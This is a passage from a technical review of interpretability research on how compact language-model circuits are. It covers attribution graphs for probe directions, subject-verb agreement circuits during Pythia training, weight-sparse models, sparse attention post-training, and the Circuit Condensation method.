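| Sentiment, 28.3 | 203 nodes; −40.4; 0% | 394 nodes; +0.4; 100% | 174 nodes; −27.7; 30% |
| Reasoning, −21.4 | 130 nodes; +5.1; 0% | 539 nodes; +0.5; 92% | 195 nodes; +10.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness, 41.9 | 168 nodes; −12.0; 25% | 297 nodes; −0.03; 100% | 190 nodes; −38.9; 67% |

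For toxicity and sentiment, removing the nodes found only in the probe graph lowers the score a lot and never changes the next token. Removing those found only in the token graph has the opposite result. (The reasoning score starts out negative, so a rise means that the signal has become weaker.)

Palit and colleagues' conclusion that separate circuits encode a concept and generate the output is too strong, because some nodes appear in both graphs. For toxicity, removing these shared nodes lowers the probe score slightly more than removing the probe-only nodes does. For truthfulness, removing the shared nodes lowers the probe score by 93% and changes the next token on two thirds of the prompts. How the nodes are grouped also depends on a cutoff. Each graph keeps only the features that account for 80% of its total effect, so a feature just below the cutoff in one graph can look exclusive to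 the other.

The model may also use the concept even when the next token doesn't change. In one of the paper's examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic remark and continues "The platform…", where the model may predict "removed". Recognising the remark as toxic could matter more for a later word or for a refusal. The attribution method also freezes attention patterns, so it misses effects on where heads attend.

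The graphs do suggest that many features help to produce a single direction. Each concept has between 325 and 377 probe-only and shared nodes in total, although some affect the score only through other nodes. Their effects are very unequal. For toxicity, two features in the first layer explain much of the difference between prompts, and when either one is active, the predicted probe score shifts by more than 17 points. A participation ratio could therefore make the computation that produces this direction look much more localised than the node count does.

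A low node count can also mean that there is little to explain. At the layer Palit and colleagues chose in Llama, the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, barely better than guessing. The probe's graph had about 11 probe-only nodes and 12 shared ones, and removing either group hardly changed the score.

### Where the results fall

These studies measured different parts of the computation, so the grid of compact or spread encodings against localised or spread computation needs a note on which part each result concerns:

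| Case | Encoding | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit in Q8 | Compact | Localised reading |
| Hidden bit in D8 | Compact | More spread reading |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Fairly compact, but not one-dimensional | Production spread over several heads |
| Toxicity direction in Gemma | One direction, chosen by the probe | Production spread over many features, with a few much stronger than the rest |
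| Task in in-context learning | Spread over many token positions | Number of components not measured |
| Digit position D | Dimensions not measured | Used mainly through attention in early layers |
| Quotient at the D token | Readable along one direction | No detectable use by the output positions |

None of these cases clearly combines a spread encoding with localised computation. This may reflect how researchers choose what to study, since a search that starts from a single direction or a small subspace tends to miss such cases.

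The difference between Q8 and D8 probably reflects the trained models, since the test was the same. The difference between D and the other two inputs in the base-digit task is probably real too, because Darade and Thorat patched the same prompts along the same route. Comparisons between studies are less reliable. Shih and colleagues' "one edge" and Gurnee and colleagues' "five heads" use different units, and masking a whole layer's attention between two tokens would not separate heads that work in parallel. The edge count also describes how a model reads a feature, while the head count describes how a model produces one.

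Editing one token worked in the state-tracking tasks but failed for in-context learning. The difference comes partly from the models, because a written state appears at one token while five examples repeat the same task. It also comes from the tests, because Cheng and Zhang left the other examples in place.

The cleanest results come from two artificial settings, a 10-layer network that only extracted digits and a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write down its state after every move. In both cases, the researchers could use a known rule to predict exactly what each edit should do. Line breaking is a more natural task in a much more capable model, but the count of heads there has weaker causal support. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that its unusually clear structure may exist because the model does the task so well, so tasks it does less well could look messier.

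Replication is uneven too. A 5-layer version of the base-digit model showed the same pattern as the 10-layer ones, including a complete switch to the donor's answer only when D differed. Shih and colleagues repeated their edit in Mistral-7B, which followed the edited state 93% of the time in Q8 and 94% in D8. They did not search for the edges in Mistral, so the evidence for a difference between a single-edge route and a more distributed one comes only from Qwen.

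## Can training make a computation more compact?

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on two nearly identical tasks and found a single-edge route for one task and a wider route for the other. Circuit size may therefore depend on both how a model was trained and how researchers search for the circuit. If so, researchers could track circuit size during training or train models to have smaller circuits.

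### An agreement circuit during ordinary training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and of ten versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seeds. The prompts come in pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb form in both. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B got 99% of pairs right and the median Pythia-410M model got 97%. At the end of training they got 95% and 92%, so the behaviour changed little after step 2,000.

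To measure the circuit's size, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject noun with RelP. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the set's activations with their means had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with their values from the other sentence in the pair had to cause at least half of the change that swapping the noun itself causes. They estimated the size of this set by testing powers of two and interpolating:

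| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median of ten seeds | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Most of the reduction came after the models had learned the behaviour but before step 18,000. The smaller sets consisted mostly of neurons from the larger ones. For example, all 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 18,000 were among the 42 in its set at step 8,000.

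The circuit can also grow. In seed 4, the training loss spiked around step 123,000 and the model lost much of its ability to do the task. It relearned agreement, but by the end of training it needed 255 neurons, only one of which had been among the 35 at step 50,000. In seed 3, the loss spiked earlier, and the circuit grew and then shrank again. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of a general pressure towards sparser circuits, but they don't have an explanation for that pressure.

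Attention heads have to carry the noun's grammatical number to the last token, where the model predicts the verb. A few late-layer heads did this throughout training, but the set of heads often changed. Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its results on the two tests. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 had the highest scores at step 2,000, at 49% and 31%. By the end of training, their scores had fallen to 4% and 14%, and a head in layer 13 scored 67%. Many of the neurons that had worked through the main layer 15 head now worked through the layer 13 head.

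The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models. In eight, the leading head's score was lower at the end of training than at step 2,000. The neurons became sparser in these models, but the transport of number between tokens mostly did not become more concentrated in one head.

For the final version of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one head, partly by hand. Replacing its activations with their means removed 78% of the model's preference, and swapping them between sentences produced 83% of the full change. Results were similar on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional value output had about the same effect as the whole head, and the other 255 dimensions had almost none. Both the encoding and its transport are therefore compact. But the circuit leaves out a weaker second head and the first layer's MLP, which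 may construct the number feature from the noun.

### Training with most weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI enforced sparsity during training by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every update and setting the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from 100% to a target, which was about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

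The researchers compared circuit sizes on 20 tasks they wrote, in which a model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. For each task, they trained a gate for every node to mean-ablate as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss low. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one without the constraint) that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

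The counting rule may explain part of the difference. The method removes nodes, not individual edges, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model, that is almost every weight. Ten neurons that read the same ten coordinates add 100 edges to the count, even if 90 of those weights hardly matter.

One circuit that they traced by hand tracks a variable's type. The code first sets the variable "current" to either an empty set or an empty string. When the name appears again later, the model has to choose between ".add", which suits a set, and "+=", which suits a string:

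1. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the token that gives the variable's initial value.
2. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 searches for the token marked with that name.
3. The same head copies the initial value from there to the current position, and the model reads off the type.

This circuit uses seven channels in two heads, but those channels have 100 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think the circuit may be hard to understand without data from the task. The string-closing circuit from earlier is better isolated, since its four main components have only 41 connections, nine of which the circuit uses.

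Sparsity also makes single weights easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an automated method to look for a description of what each weight does. It finds one for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that strongly affect the loss in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the pruned circuits show what the sparse models compute. A critique of this work, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

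Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Zero weights are attractive, according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, because they guarantee sparse interactions, with no small interfering connections left over.

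Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model alongside learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models at each layer. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's channel for quote type to the value it takes for single quotes, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

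### Changing attention in an existing model

Adapting an existing model avoids the need to train a sparse one from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every link through which an attention head can move information from one token to another. The head's queries and keys determine how likely each gate is to be open. Further training reduces the number of open gates while holding the model's loss near a chosen target.

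After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 originally. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, used 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25 originally.

To recover 90% of the logit difference, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many links, depending on the task. On one prompt that required GPT-2 to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. The head counts are better evidence of a simpler computation than the link counts, because a model with so few active links necessarily has circuits with few links.

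### Fine-tuning can concentrate or spread attribution

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, may make computations less concentrated. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters before and after further training, mainly on mathematics. The researchers used gradients to score the edges between whole attention and MLP blocks.

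In the three pairs trained on answers that the model itself generated, average scores generally rose and extreme scores became less dominant. Kurtosis, which is high when a few edges have extreme scores, fell from 303 to 189 for DeepSeek-Math in one setting. The fourth pair used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Its kurtosis also fell, but its average scores did not consistently rise.

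Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as showing more redundant and flexible information flow. However, they did not extract a circuit or test whether the models had become harder to disrupt by ablation. They also scored each model on its own written solutions, so both the text and the weights differed between models. Their other measure, entropy, describes how varied the score sizes are, so it can rise even if the number of edges that matter does not.

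Senthil Kumar found the opposite effect after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on the correct answers. On short tasks such as the Mary and John task, the participation ratio, or effective number of edges, fell to 0.76 of its starting value, with decreases in 23 of 32 settings. The circuits found in later searches were about half the size of those in the original models. Senthil Kumar also tried reinforcement learning, but the sampled answers were either nearly always wrong or nearly always right, so the rewards gave the models little to learn from. It is unclear whether the type of training or the type of task explains the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results.

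### Training a model to use fewer edges

Senthil Kumar's own method, Circuit Condensation, explicitly trains a model to perform one behaviour through a smaller circuit. It starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with integrated gradients.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked edges, up to 30% of those remaining, so that they carry values from the corrupted prompt.
3. Train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, so that the remaining circuit's output probabilities match the original model's.
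4. Check the result on separate prompts. Keep the cut only if task accuracy stays within five percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rises by at most 5%. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

The adapter learns from the original model's probabilities because training on the correct answers could teach it a new solution that uses whichever edges remain. The accuracy check covers both the circuit and the adapted model with all its edges open, so the procedure cannot shrink the circuit by damaging the full model.

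Condensation produced smaller circuits than the strongest published method for frozen models in 30 of 32 settings, across four tasks and eight models of up to four billion parameters. The reduction averaged 8.1-fold and reached 316-fold. It was about 18-fold on the Mary and John task and on induction, but only 5.1-fold on subject-verb agreement and 2.7-fold on docstrings. In the worst case, condensation kept 1,877 edges, while the frozen method kept 798.

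When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without training the adapter, the circuits were larger in 29 of 32 settings, by 7.4 times on average. Training the adapter without cutting edges left the participation ratio almost unchanged, at 0.99 of its starting value. In settings that ended with 16 edges or fewer, circuits condensed by gradual cutting had a median accuracy of 97%, compared with 3% for circuits cut straight to the same size and then trained.

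Training the model to condense its circuit for the Mary and John task made that circuit a median of 16 times smaller under an ordinary search, but circuits for the other three tasks typically stayed the same size.

Nineteen circuits had 13 edges or fewer, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset. Eleven had no smaller subset that worked. The worst of the other eight had 12 edges when three were enough. These tests do not rule out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the model, or one that different training could produce. An alternative to condensation trained the gates and adapter together. It failed to find a valid circuit in 20 settings, but for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small it needed only 5 edges, where condensation kept 58.

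Those 58 edges connect 24 heads, compared with 61 heads in a frozen circuit of matched accuracy. Wang and colleagues had identified roles for 17 of the 24 and for 25 of the 61. Condensation therefore mostly removed heads without a known role, but it also removed the previous-token heads and three of the eight backup name movers. The remaining components can do the task, but they do not fully explain how GPT-2 small does it.

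### Does the small circuit describe the original model?

The adapter changes the model's weights, so a condensed circuit could describe a new way of doing the task. Senthil Kumar gives several kinds of evidence against this.

The condensed circuits use edges that already ranked highly in the original models. In the median setting, the frozen circuit contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of a random set of the same size. Much of this overlap is expected because condensation begins by ranking the original model's edges with the same method and removing the lowest-ranked ones. The same edges could also carry different information after the weights change.

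The circuits' outputs are also close to the original models'. Circuit and original chose the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and the median KL divergence was 0.215. At that divergence, a token drawn from the original model's predictions is, on average, about 1.24 times as probable under the original model as under the circuit. The adapter was trained to match these probabilities, so a close match on new prompts shows that the training worked, but two different computations could still produce such similar outputs.

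Predicting errors is a less direct product of the training objective. For each prompt, Senthil Kumar used the circuit's preference for the correct answer over the alternatives to predict whether the original model would answer correctly. A score of 1 means that every prompt the original model got wrong ranked below every prompt it got right, and 0.5 is chance. Condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for frozen circuits with the same number of edges. The condensed circuits scored higher in 10 of the 11 settings that allowed the comparison.

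Still, the frozen circuits had most of their edges removed to match the condensed ones in size. At full size, they scored 0.981. All 11 settings involved agreement or induction, so this test did not cover the Mary and John circuit.

Another experiment gives some evidence that condensation changes the computation. Senthil Kumar swapped the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers between Mary and John prompts, and counted how often the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. The answer changed as predicted 93% of the time in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the frozen circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore fits the account better than the unmodified model does, although the account describes the unmodified model. The cuts may have removed other routes that would have preserved the original answer, but those routes are part of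 how the original model works.

The adapted models are also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by a median of 9% on Wikipedia articles not used in the procedure, although it stayed within the 5% limit on the prompts used for checking. Some circuits also depend on the choice of replacement value. With means instead of corrupted values, a 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma 3 1B got every answer wrong.

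A circuit's size doesn't include the adapter, and training can also move computation inside components, where it doesn't add to the edge count. If one MLP learned to compute an answer that five heads used to supply in parts, the circuit would lose most of its edges, but the MLP would compute more. Senthil Kumar examined one adapter from each of the four model families, and in all four the largest individual weight changes were in the MLPs.
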